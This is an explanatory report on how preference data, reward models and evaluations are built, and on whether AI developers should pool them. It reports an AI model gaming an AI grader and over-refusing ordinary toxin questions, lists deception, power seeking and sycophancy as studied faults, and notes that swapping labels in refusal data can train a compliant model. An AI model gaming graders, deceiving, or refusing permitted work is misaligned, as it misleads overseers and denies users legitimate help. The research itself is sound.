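# Sharing Preference Data, Reward Models and Evaluations Between AI Developers

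## How preference data, reward models and evaluations are made and used

AI developers build language models in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer trains the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training relies on human judgement. People compare answers, the developer trains on their comparisons, and tests measure whether the model's behaviour has improved. The goal is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, users and the public intend, even when nobody is checking it.

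Preference data are records of a prompt, two or more answers to it, and a judgement of which answer is better. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people would prefer. Evaluations are tests of how a model or a reward model behaves. Developers mostly pay for their own data, reward models and evaluations, and keep them private. Whether pooling some of this material, as drug companies pool some early research, would speed up their progress on alignment depends a good deal on what it contains and how closely it is tied to the model it came from.

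Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives a simple example of what post-training changes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

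### From a prompt to a training example

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of the process. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have added a great deal since, but textbooks still teach the steps in this order.

Collecting preference data starts with prompts. Most of OpenAI's came from customers typing into a test interface, and labellers wrote the rest. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. A model already trained on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers then produced several answers to each new prompt. The answers could differ because a language model picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed.

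In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff" and adds that it is basically just physics. A labeller picks the first. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as one training example.

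Labellers apply a written standard as well as personal taste. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, screened them with a test, and gave them detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore label the same pair of answers in opposite ways within one project, which is a reason to be careful with any label that comes without its instructions.

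Labellers often mark how much better one answer is than another, on a five-point scale that allows ties or an eight-point scale that doesn't. Almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8*. Both answers may be wrong, since the chosen one only has to be better than the other.

To save labellers' time, OpenAI asked them to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward-model set produced far more than 33,000 comparisons. These comparisons are noisy, since any two of the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

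### The Bradley–Terry model

A pile of choices is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has an underlying score r, and that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

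The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a coin toss. The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. For each training pair, the developer computes a loss, a measure of how badly the reward model predicted the labeller's choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

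Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.2 and the vague answer 0.2. The gap of 1.0 means a predicted probability of 0.73 that a labeller picks the Rayleigh answer. If the labeller does, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks the vague answer, which has a predicted probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The push is strong when the reward model ranked the two in the wrong order and weak when it already scored the chosen answer much higher.

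The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 6 to both, giving 7.2 and 6.2, leaves the probability at 0.73 and the loss at 0.31. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences if they differ by an amount that can vary with the prompt but not with the answer. So if one company's reward model gives an answer a score of 1.2 and another company's gives it 7.2, we can't tell from the scores which model rates it more highly. Averaging the two scores or setting a common pass mark of 5 would be meaningless for the same reason.

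Developers sometimes fix the offset by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that fixing the reward of a reference answer lets the data determine a unique reward function, so two organizations could in principle agree on a reference answer for every prompt. I would still not expect their scores to match, because the gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently the labellers chose between them. The fitted gap is 1.0 if 73% of one company's labellers prefer an answer, and 2.2 if 90% of another's do.

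Reward models can still be compared by how they rank answers. Each can rank two answers to the same prompt, and anyone with fresh human labels can count how often its ranking matches those labels. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on pairs held back from training, their calibration and the behaviour they lead to. It warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

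The formula also assumes that one set of scores lies behind everybody's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes where this fails. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Labellers also have different tastes, and identifying which groups have which tastes requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. Pooling makes this worse because companies may give their labellers different standards. If one company's labellers reward brevity and another's reward thoroughness, a reward model fitted to the merged pairs will apply a standard somewhere between the two that neither company wrote down.

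Within a single team, reward models seem to lose only a little accuracy on labellers they weren't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data. But all these labellers worked for one client under one set of instructions.

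### Training the policy

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts at this stage and needed no human labels for them because the reward model provided the scores.

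Left alone, this loop would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and trains the policy to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is accurate mainly on answers like the ones labellers compared, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. This reduces overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

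The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives only the two sky answers, with equal probability. With β at 1, the probability of the Rayleigh answer rises from 50% to 73%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 88%, and with β at 0.1 to almost 100%. Choosing β therefore means deciding how far to trust the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same best policy, so the arbitrary offsets do no harm here.

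In 2022, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers can also use a reward model in simpler ways. In rejection sampling, the developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and fine-tunes the policy on those. Best-of-N sampling skips the fine-tuning and gives the user the highest-scoring answer.

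Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rearranges the equation for the best policy so that an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The developer then trains the policy by using this score in the Bradley–Terry loss. A developer using this method could share its preference pairs but would have no standalone reward model to share.

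### AI feedback, checkable rewards and rubrics

Manning's textbook chapter *Alignment through principles* calls human labellers the bottleneck for reward modelling, because a team needs new labels whenever it updates its assistant for a new product or policy. With AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead, usually against written principles. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, says a human preference judgement costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt and an AI judgement costs under one cent, and that AI feedback has become the default.

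Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences, which are cheaper, have little noise and more bias. More data tends to average out noise but not bias. For example, models used as judges are known to favour their own writing. Lambert also reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, though nobody outside the labs has mapped how much human and AI preference data they use.

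For some tasks, a program can score answers without anyone having to judge them. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against test cases, and return 1 or 0. These scores are called verifiable rewards. Similar checks can produce preference pairs. For example, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without that condition, and use a few lines of code to check which answer is in lowercase.

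Most questions about medicine or law have no such check. A rubric breaks the judgement into a written checklist instead. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and gave each item a weight: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A second model checks each item, and the reward is

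(total weight of the items the answer satisfies) / (total weight of all items)

An answer that meets two essential items and one optional item but misses an important one scores 2.3 out of 3.0, or 0.77. A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single item, which a program can check.

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics by training a small open model on medical prompts and scoring it on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Their most successful variant gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead of adding up scores for each item. In one comparison, models trained with a judge that had no rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%. Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer raised that to 32.0%, and rubrics written by a model with one raised it to 35.9%, about level with the 34.8% from human-written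 rubrics. This suggests that developers need to pay experts for reference answers more than for rubrics. Rubrics can also help where a checkable answer exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a mixture of rubric and verifiable rewards did better than either alone.

### Evaluations

Evaluations use many of the same parts, including prompts, model answers and labellers. To compare two policies, a developer can collect their answers to prompts that neither has trained on and ask labellers which answers they prefer. OpenAI did this and found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Other evaluations use fixed questions with known answers or, like HealthBench, score answers against rubrics. A model often marks the answers.

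Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it scores the chosen answer higher in pairs held back from training. This test is convenient but indirect, and Lambert calls such accuracy a proxy for a proxy. The developer wants a good policy, and a reward model can predict labels well without leading to one.

A test can also be used as training material, because any rubric good enough to mark an answer can serve as a reward. In the comparison above, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and kept 1,000 others for testing.

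### How developers buy human data

Few developers employ all their own labellers. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how they usually buy data from vendors. The developer first has to find a vendor, and vendors with a limited supply of skilled workers favour customers with big budgets and well-known names. The two sides then agree on an instruction document covering priorities and awkward cases, and the data arrive in weekly batches. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with the first weeks spent largely on calibration. The developer discards much of the early data and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

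Batches arrive weekly partly because developers want on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. A team without a working training pipeline can end up paying for batches it cannot yet use, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data is probably never used to train a final model. Contracts often forbid releasing the data afterwards.

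At $1 to $10 per judgement, $500,000 would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 human comparisons if it were all spent on labels. Getting 50,000 judgements from an AI would cost less than $500, and 500,000 would cost less than $5,000. How much developers save by pooling ordinary comparisons therefore depends heavily on whether humans need to make them.

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Mercor, a vendor that supplies doctors, lawyers and other specialists, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report relaying The Information. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. EconoTimes'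 *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate of about $500 million a year for the six largest.

硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes demand for AI data moving from labels to tasks, simulated working environments and the programs that check results. It puts the price of a single record of a user's actions at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and of one with a complete workplace procedure at around 10,000. A shared pool made up only of answer comparisons would leave out much of what this newer spending buys.

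### What developers could share

The material comes apart into pieces that a developer could share separately:

| Item | What it contains | What a recipient could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Requests from users, labellers or models | Generate answers with its own model and collect new labels |
| Answers | Text that one or more models produced | Have them judged again under its own instructions |
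| Labels | Which answer won, and sometimes by how much | Train a reward model or policy, given the prompts and answers |
| Labeller instructions | Priorities, definitions, awkward cases, sometimes rubrics | Produce new labels to the same standard |
| Reward model weights | The parameters of a trained reward model | Score new answers without holding the original data |
| Tests | Prompts with reference answers, rubrics or checking programs | Measure a model, or train one |

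Prompts may expose customers. The instructions given to labellers contain no customer data, but they reveal what a company wants its model to do, and outsiders almost never get them. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it. Without such instructions, nobody outside a company can check whether its model's behaviour matches what its labellers were told to prefer.

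## What "precompetitive" means, and the argument for sharing

Rival companies have done some research together for at least a century. Nintil's *R&D Consortia*, a short history of the practice, mentions British consortia that existed by 1917. In 1952 most of Britain's aircraft makers agreed to build a large wind tunnel that none could afford alone, and they divided time in it according to how much each had paid. They could all test their designs there and still compete to sell aircraft.

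By the 1980s governments were paying for joint research of this kind and calling it precompetitive. In a written answer in October 1984, a British minister used the word for a national computing programme and 30 or more smaller "club" projects (Hansard, 1984). The same year, the European Community launched ESPRIT, a programme of joint research in information technology, and offered to pay half the cost of projects if the research was precompetitive. Salén and Ballor (2026), in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, explain that this condition made ESPRIT look like technology policy rather than a transfer of power over industry to Brussels. Ledeboer (1992), in *The ESPRIT of a European R&D network*, also gives a legal reason: precompetitive research did not conflict with European rules against cartels. Because the word was chosen partly to reassure national governments and competition lawyers,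 it needs a stricter definition before anyone can use it to decide what AI developers should share.

### A test

Drug companies have come closer to a definition of "precompetitive". *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, the Institute of Medicine's summary of a 2010 workshop on cancer research, reports that a speaker from Merck borrowed a definition from the software industry: "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all". *Pre-competitive Collaboration in Pharma* (Gastfriend and Lee, 2015) quotes a different definition from the Pistoia Alliance, which drug companies set up to agree on common research standards. It describes data that are "essential to innovation, but provide little competitive advantage".

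The first definition is about timing and the second is about commercial value, so the same work can be precompetitive under one but not the other. Merck and AstraZeneca each put an experimental cancer drug into a joint trial when neither drug was near approval. Although this was early research by two competitors, Pearl Huang, who arranged it for Merck, told the workshop that she did not consider it precompetitive, because success would give the partners a huge advantage. Other speakers were happy to share data from failed trials, some of which come late in a drug's development. Both views make sense if "precompetitive" depends on commercial value rather than timing.

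An input to research is precompetitive, then, if it meets four conditions:

1. All the rivals need it.
2. None of them wins customers by owning it.
3. Making it jointly saves money that they would otherwise each spend on the same work.
4. They go on competing with the products they build from it.

The wind tunnel meets all four. The Merck–AstraZeneca trial fails the second.

What companies consider precompetitive can change. At a later workshop, covered in the Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), Aidan Power of Pfizer said that a few years earlier his company would have counted chemistry and product quality as competitive, but that even these were now open to discussion. Some consortia decide what is precompetitive project by project. The Biomarkers Consortium, for example, validates biological measurements that can show whether a treatment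 is working, but it turns down any that bear directly on a drug one company is developing.

### Four arrangements that people call sharing

A company might welcome one kind of sharing and refuse another. Open publication lets anyone use the results, including competitors who contributed nothing. The Structural Genomics Consortium, which works out the shapes of proteins, requires its partners to release all output without patents, according to SGC's *Patent-free pact pushes the boundaries of precompetitive research*. Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The science commons in health research*, describes a 1996 meeting in Bermuda at which the main laboratories sequencing the human genome agreed to release their DNA data daily.

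A members-only pool restricts the results to those who pay or contribute. SEMATECH, which American chip makers founded in 1987, at first charged each member 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A member could patent an innovation from the joint work only if it let all other members use the innovation without royalties. At MCC, an earlier American consortium, full members could see its proprietary technology, while smaller associates paid less for less access.

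Federated learning lets several organizations train one model without showing one another their data. Each trains the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator, which combines them. Drug companies have tried this with chemical data. AI developers could use it to train a joint reward model, though no developer could inspect all the labels behind it.

Under a common standard, companies keep their data and agree only on how to record them. One Pistoia project aimed to define a standard that would let a scientist run the same query on any company's electronic lab notebooks. The European Communities (1988) made international standards one of ESPRIT's three aims. AI developers could agree on a scale for how harmful a request is, or on a format for rubrics, without exchanging any labels. According to slides on industry consortia from the National Academies, the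 main difficulty is that a new standard succeeds only if enough companies adopt it.

Many members of American research consortia organize their work so that know-how does not spread, according to a study of consortium contracts by Suzanne Majewski, an economist in the US Justice Department's antitrust division. Nintil reports that only 15% of the consortia in her sample let scientists and engineers move between members' facilities, and that most aimed to cut costs and duplication rather than combine different skills. An AI pool organized this way would save its members money, but they would learn little from each other.

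### Hard cases

"Alignment data" is too broad a category for the test to be applied to it as a whole. It covers most of what developers collect after pretraining, including material that plainly helps sell products, so the test has to be applied to each item separately.

| Item | Do all rivals need it? | Does owning it win customers? | Does joint work save money? | Does rivalry survive? | Result |
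| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels on refusing weapons requests | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Preferences about tone and personality | No, each wants its own | Yes | Little | Less of it | Fails |
| Expert coding comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less of it | Fails |
| Labeller instructions | Definitions yes, priorities no | Priorities may | On definitions | Yes, if priorities stay private | Splits |
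| Tests for deception | Yes | Only if safety sells | Yes | Yes | Depends |

Few people would choose an assistant because it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, and one company's chemists would probably label that request the same way as another's. Borderline requests can affect which assistant people choose. A pharmacologist whose assistant refuses ordinary questions about toxins may switch to a competitor, and doesn't care whether the model was unable to answer or had learned not to. So the comparisons that teach a model which borderline requests to refuse have commercial value, while those for clear refusals do not. The four conditions also don't address danger. A preference record for a weapons request may contain the harmful answer that the labeller rejected, so a set of such records could pass the test and still be unfit for open publication.

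Preferences about tone are unsuitable for sharing because a company that wants a brisk assistant needs different labels from one that wants a warm assistant. Merging the two sets would give both companies a blander product.

Comparisons of code are closer to the Merck–AstraZeneca trial. Every developer needs them and the experts who make them are expensive, so a joint project would save considerable money. Two developers might well agree to share the cost, as the two drug companies did, but they would be forming a commercial alliance because customers pay for good code.

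Labeller instructions resemble the standard operating procedures of diagnostic laboratories. Marcia Eisenberg of LabCorp, a large American diagnostics company, told the workshop at which Power spoke that these procedures were part of "the heart of what makes us competitively different". Laboratories often use the same technology, so their procedures set them apart. AI developers are in a similar position, since many use the same published training methods and buy from the same vendors. But laboratories share their terminology, and AI developers could also share definitions of terms such as "medical advice" while keeping private their rules for what to do when helpfulness and caution conflict. Eisenberg saw no problem in sharing much of this material, but expected her legal and compliance staff to disagree.

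Whether tests for deception are precompetitive depends on the market. If customers won't pay more for an honest model, owning a better test brings in no revenue and the test is precompetitive. If banks and hospitals do choose models for their honesty, a developer with a better private test can find faults that its competitors miss and sell a more trustworthy product. Even then it has a reason to share, because buyers will trust a test more if the seller didn't write it. At the cancer workshop, Bryn Williams-Jones of Pfizer said of drug research that "Precompetitive is not what you've got, but what you do with it." AI developers could likewise use one test and compete on their scores, keeping private the training methods that raise them.

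OpenAI and Anthropic have acted as though some tests can be shared. In 2025 they carried out a joint evaluation, partly to find blind spots in each company's internal tests. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the evaluation covered only models already released to the public. He suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, though commercial secrecy would explain it equally well.

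### Who wants safety work treated this way

Gastfriend and Lee made the comparison with drug research in a 2015 study for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They thought AI safety research could be a public good for the industry, something one company can use without using it up and can't easily keep from others. Companies would pool money and staff in a joint body, share the results, and each spend less than they would alone. Gastfriend and Lee preferred to keep patents and other property claims out of safety research. Failing that, they wanted the joint body to own the patents and license them to its members.

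Later proposals rest more on the pressure of competition. In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI warned that rivalry could lead companies to under-invest in safety, and recommended joint technical work and common standards. Chesbrough's *Competitor collaboration before a crisis* (2020) used examples from other industries to argue that AI companies should start working together before something goes wrong. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants developers to exchange alignment methods and evaluation metrics and to run joint tests, though he expects them to keep competing in other respects. His list does not mention preference data or reward models. After the 2025 evaluation, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked how the industry could set a standard for safety and collaboration while its members fight over talent, users and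 products. He was speaking to TechCrunch, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* relays his remarks.

According to Nintil, the management scholar Michael Porter thought research alliances between competitors should be illegal. In AI, people more often disagree about where safety work stops. The Future of Life Institute (2017) interviewed AI researchers and ethicists about a principle that calls for a cooperative research culture, and they interpreted it differently because it does not separate safety from development in general. Someone who reads it as covering only safety could support joint tests for deception and oppose a pool of coding comparisons without contradiction.

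### The argument in four premises

None of these writers goes step by step through the argument for pooling feedback and tests. The argument depends on four premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

1. *A lack of shared feedback and tests holds alignment research back.* A university group can rarely afford a $500,000 labelling contract, and outsiders can't check a company's results without its tests. Against this, one can argue that the real shortage is of methods for judging work that people cannot easily check, and that AI feedback has already made ordinary comparisons almost free.

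2. *What one organization makes works for others.* A protein has the same shape whoever measures it, which is why drug companies can use one another's structures. But a preference label records what particular people thought of two particular answers under particular instructions, and it may be of little use for a model that writes different answers.

3. *Left alone, organizations supply too little of it.* A company that pays for a good test bears the whole cost, while the benefits of safer AI go largely to other people. Companies do sometimes pay for open research when it suits them, as several drug companies did in genomics, and if customers value safety they may pay for enough of it without a pool.

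4. *The costs in misuse and lost advantage are bearable.* Companies can overrate what they stand to lose. When Merck published the structure of a protein that its HIV drug targeted, many employees thought it was giving away "the keys to the kingdom", but the cancer workshop heard that publication had no effect on Merck's HIV programme. Preference data carry an additional risk, since anyone can swap the chosen and rejected answers in a set of refusal data and train a model to comply, and nobody can recall the data after publication.

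Cook-Deegan offers some support for the third premise. He found that established drug companies funded open genomics partly to stop start-ups from restricting access to knowledge the companies all needed, and he thought it "foolhardy" to expect industry to fund it consistently. But his evidence comes from one field in an unusual period, and AI developers may not face the same threat from start-ups.

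The four-part test directly addresses lost advantage, but not misuse or whether the research needs the material at all. It also relies on part of the second premise, because joint labelling saves no money if every developer has to relabel everything for its own model.

The third and fourth premises also limit the argument. A company is most likely to underfund the items that earn it little, and it also loses the least by giving those items away. Labels for clear weapons refusals are one example, whereas developers already pay well for expert coding comparisons and would lose the most by sharing them. The case for pooling is therefore strongest for material that matters a good deal to the public but little to any one company's sales.

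How developers share also matters. If misuse is the only obstacle, a members-only pool with strict access rules might prevent it. If labels don't work across models, a bigger pool won't help, but developers could still benefit from common definitions and instructions for labeling their own models' answers.

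## What has already been shared, and whether more would help

If a lack of shared feedback and tests holds alignment research back, the feedback that developers have already published should have noticeably helped people who couldn't have paid for it themselves. Developers have now published enough feedback to check whether it did.

### The main releases

Anthropic published the preference dataset HH-RLHF in 2022 ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless"). Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which Anthropic then listed as the rejected one.

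OpenAssistant, a volunteer project organized by the German non-profit LAION, followed in 2023 with a dataset written entirely by people. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote questions and answers and ranked one another's work, in 35 languages. Later that year, a team led from Tsinghua University released UltraFeedback, which needed hardly any human work. The team collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

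PRISM (2024) and Meta's Community Alignment (2025) record who the raters were as well as what they chose. The 1,500 participants in PRISM came from 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves and rated answers from 21 models. Meta's researchers compared people in five countries with 21 leading models and found that the people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers did. A labeller with unusual tastes often has no suitable answer to pick, and collecting more labels on the same answers doesn't help. For Community Alignment, Meta therefore prompted a model to give deliberately different answers for people to choose from.

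For HelpSteer2 (2024), NVIDIA paid annotators to rate answers on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. It later added direct comparisons with written reasons, and HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) extended the work to science, programming and more languages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3 in 2024 with its training code and its preference pairs, which an AI judge had labelled. The Chinese company Skywork published reward models instead of labels. For Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), people carefully checked a limited set of comparisons, which language models then used as a guide for judging millions more.

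| Release | Who judged | Approximate size | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 170,000 comparisons | MIT |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 161,000 messages, 461,000 quality ratings | Apache 2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64,000 prompts, 256,000 answers | MIT |
| PRISM | Survey participants | 8,000 conversations, 68,000 rated answers | CC BY for human text, CC BY-NC for model text |
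| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | 10,000 pairs of answers | CC BY |
| Tülu 3 | AI judge | 300,000 pairs | ODC-BY |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Paid annotators | 40,000 comparisons | CC BY |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | People and models | Eight reward models, trained on 26 million pairs | Varies by model |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators | Almost 200,000 comparisons | CC BY |

Of these licences, only CC BY-NC rules out commercial use. HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and the two HelpSteer sets together hold about 420,000 human comparisons. Meta collected more than 1.4 million for Llama 2 alone and did not release them.

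### What other people built with them

Open data, including comparisons from its competitor Anthropic, let Meta start training reward models for Llama 2, released in 2023, before its own labels came in. Over a million of the roughly 1.5 million open comparisons came from votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Meta kept the open comparisons in the mix once it had its own labels, since they did no measurable harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Its safety reward model used all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Meta still bought 1.4 million comparisons of its own.

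Smaller groups have relied on the releases more heavily. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used UltraFeedback and direct preference optimization to train the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. It outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4 grades the answers. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, the Tülu 3 pairs and two other open sets essential building blocks for many open models.

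Academics still use the oldest datasets. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (March 2026), Afzali, Jeon and Brbić tested a new training method on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and a set of summaries that OpenAI had released. They scored the summaries with a reward model that OpenAssistant published in 2023. A university group could not have bought that material for one experiment, so the first premise was right about the early years. It's less clear what the continued use of HH-RLHF tells us. Its replies came from models that are now more than four years old, and researchers may use it to keep their results comparable with earlier papers, rather than because it's the best material for the question.

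### What nobody has released

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected the data. He identifies the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent human preference data released for models. Community Alignment is larger, but Meta did not release it as training data for a particular model.

This gap limits what outsiders can study. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat Tülu 3's post-training with different instructions to the AI judge and see how the finished model changes, but nobody outside a company can do the same with human labellers. An outsider can't, for instance, reverse an instruction that puts truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, pay the same workforce for new labels and see how the final model changes. According to Lambert, many new teams avoid the problem by using AI feedback or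 somebody else's reward model instead of human data.

Companies also disclose less than they used to. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the public documents for six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The documents usually describe the labelling task well but include much less about who the labellers were or how the company trained them. The recent ones don't disclose how companies collected human feedback. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the secrecy over preference pairs to licensing restrictions and concerns about intellectual property.

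Open human feedback is scarce, but the shortage slows researchers down only if they still need people to choose between answers.

### Whether human labels are still the scarce input

Afzali and colleagues tried to find out how few human labels they could manage with. They took a random 30% of a dataset's human comparisons and trained a very small model on them, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to predict which answer people would prefer. The small model then labelled the other 70%. Finally, they trained a larger model on those machine labels and gave each pair a weight that depended on how sure the small model was:

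weight = 2 × (sigmoid(score gap) − 0.5)

A pair with a score gap of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.46, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 gets 0.05, so near-ties hardly count. On HH-RLHF, a larger model trained on labels from a model with only 125 million parameters did better than one trained on the human labels. It still did better when the researchers cut the human-labelled share to 20%, or 34,000 comparisons.

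One explanation for the result is that human choices are noisy, and a model that has learned the general pattern can discount the pairs on which people were more or less guessing. However, Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they measured success by how often an existing reward model scored the new answers above those of the starting model. The models used for labelling, training and scoring had all learned from earlier human preferences. The experiment shows that 34,000 comparisons can work as well as 170,000, but not that a developer could start without any.

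Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, did start from none, at least for their own training pairs. They had a language model write a question about a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They labelled the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. They made 27,000 such pairs and trained a reward model that can look things up before it decides. On test questions built in the same way, it was right 91% of the time, while an older open reward model from Skywork scored 49%, about what guessing would give. Much of that gap is probably due to the new model having trained on the same kind of pair. On two tests that were not built this way, which are more informative, it averaged 78.5%, and a rival trained on 420,000 pairs averaged 78.1%.

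For many purposes, then, a developer can replace human comparisons with a document, a program that checks the answer or a rubric. An AI judge can, for example, compare answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and is public, so other developers can read it too. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. The fewer detailed rules a specification contains, the more depends on the judge's interpretation, which people still have to check.

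Errors in AI feedback also differ from errors in human feedback. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of one model, but if he is right, more AI labels would make the problem worse, and a modest number of careful human labels would help more than their share of the data suggests.

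### Ten failures and very little new data

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come closer to testing the first premise directly. They asked whether AI agents could fix known faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and what the agents needed in order to do it. The ten faults included deception, hallucination, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

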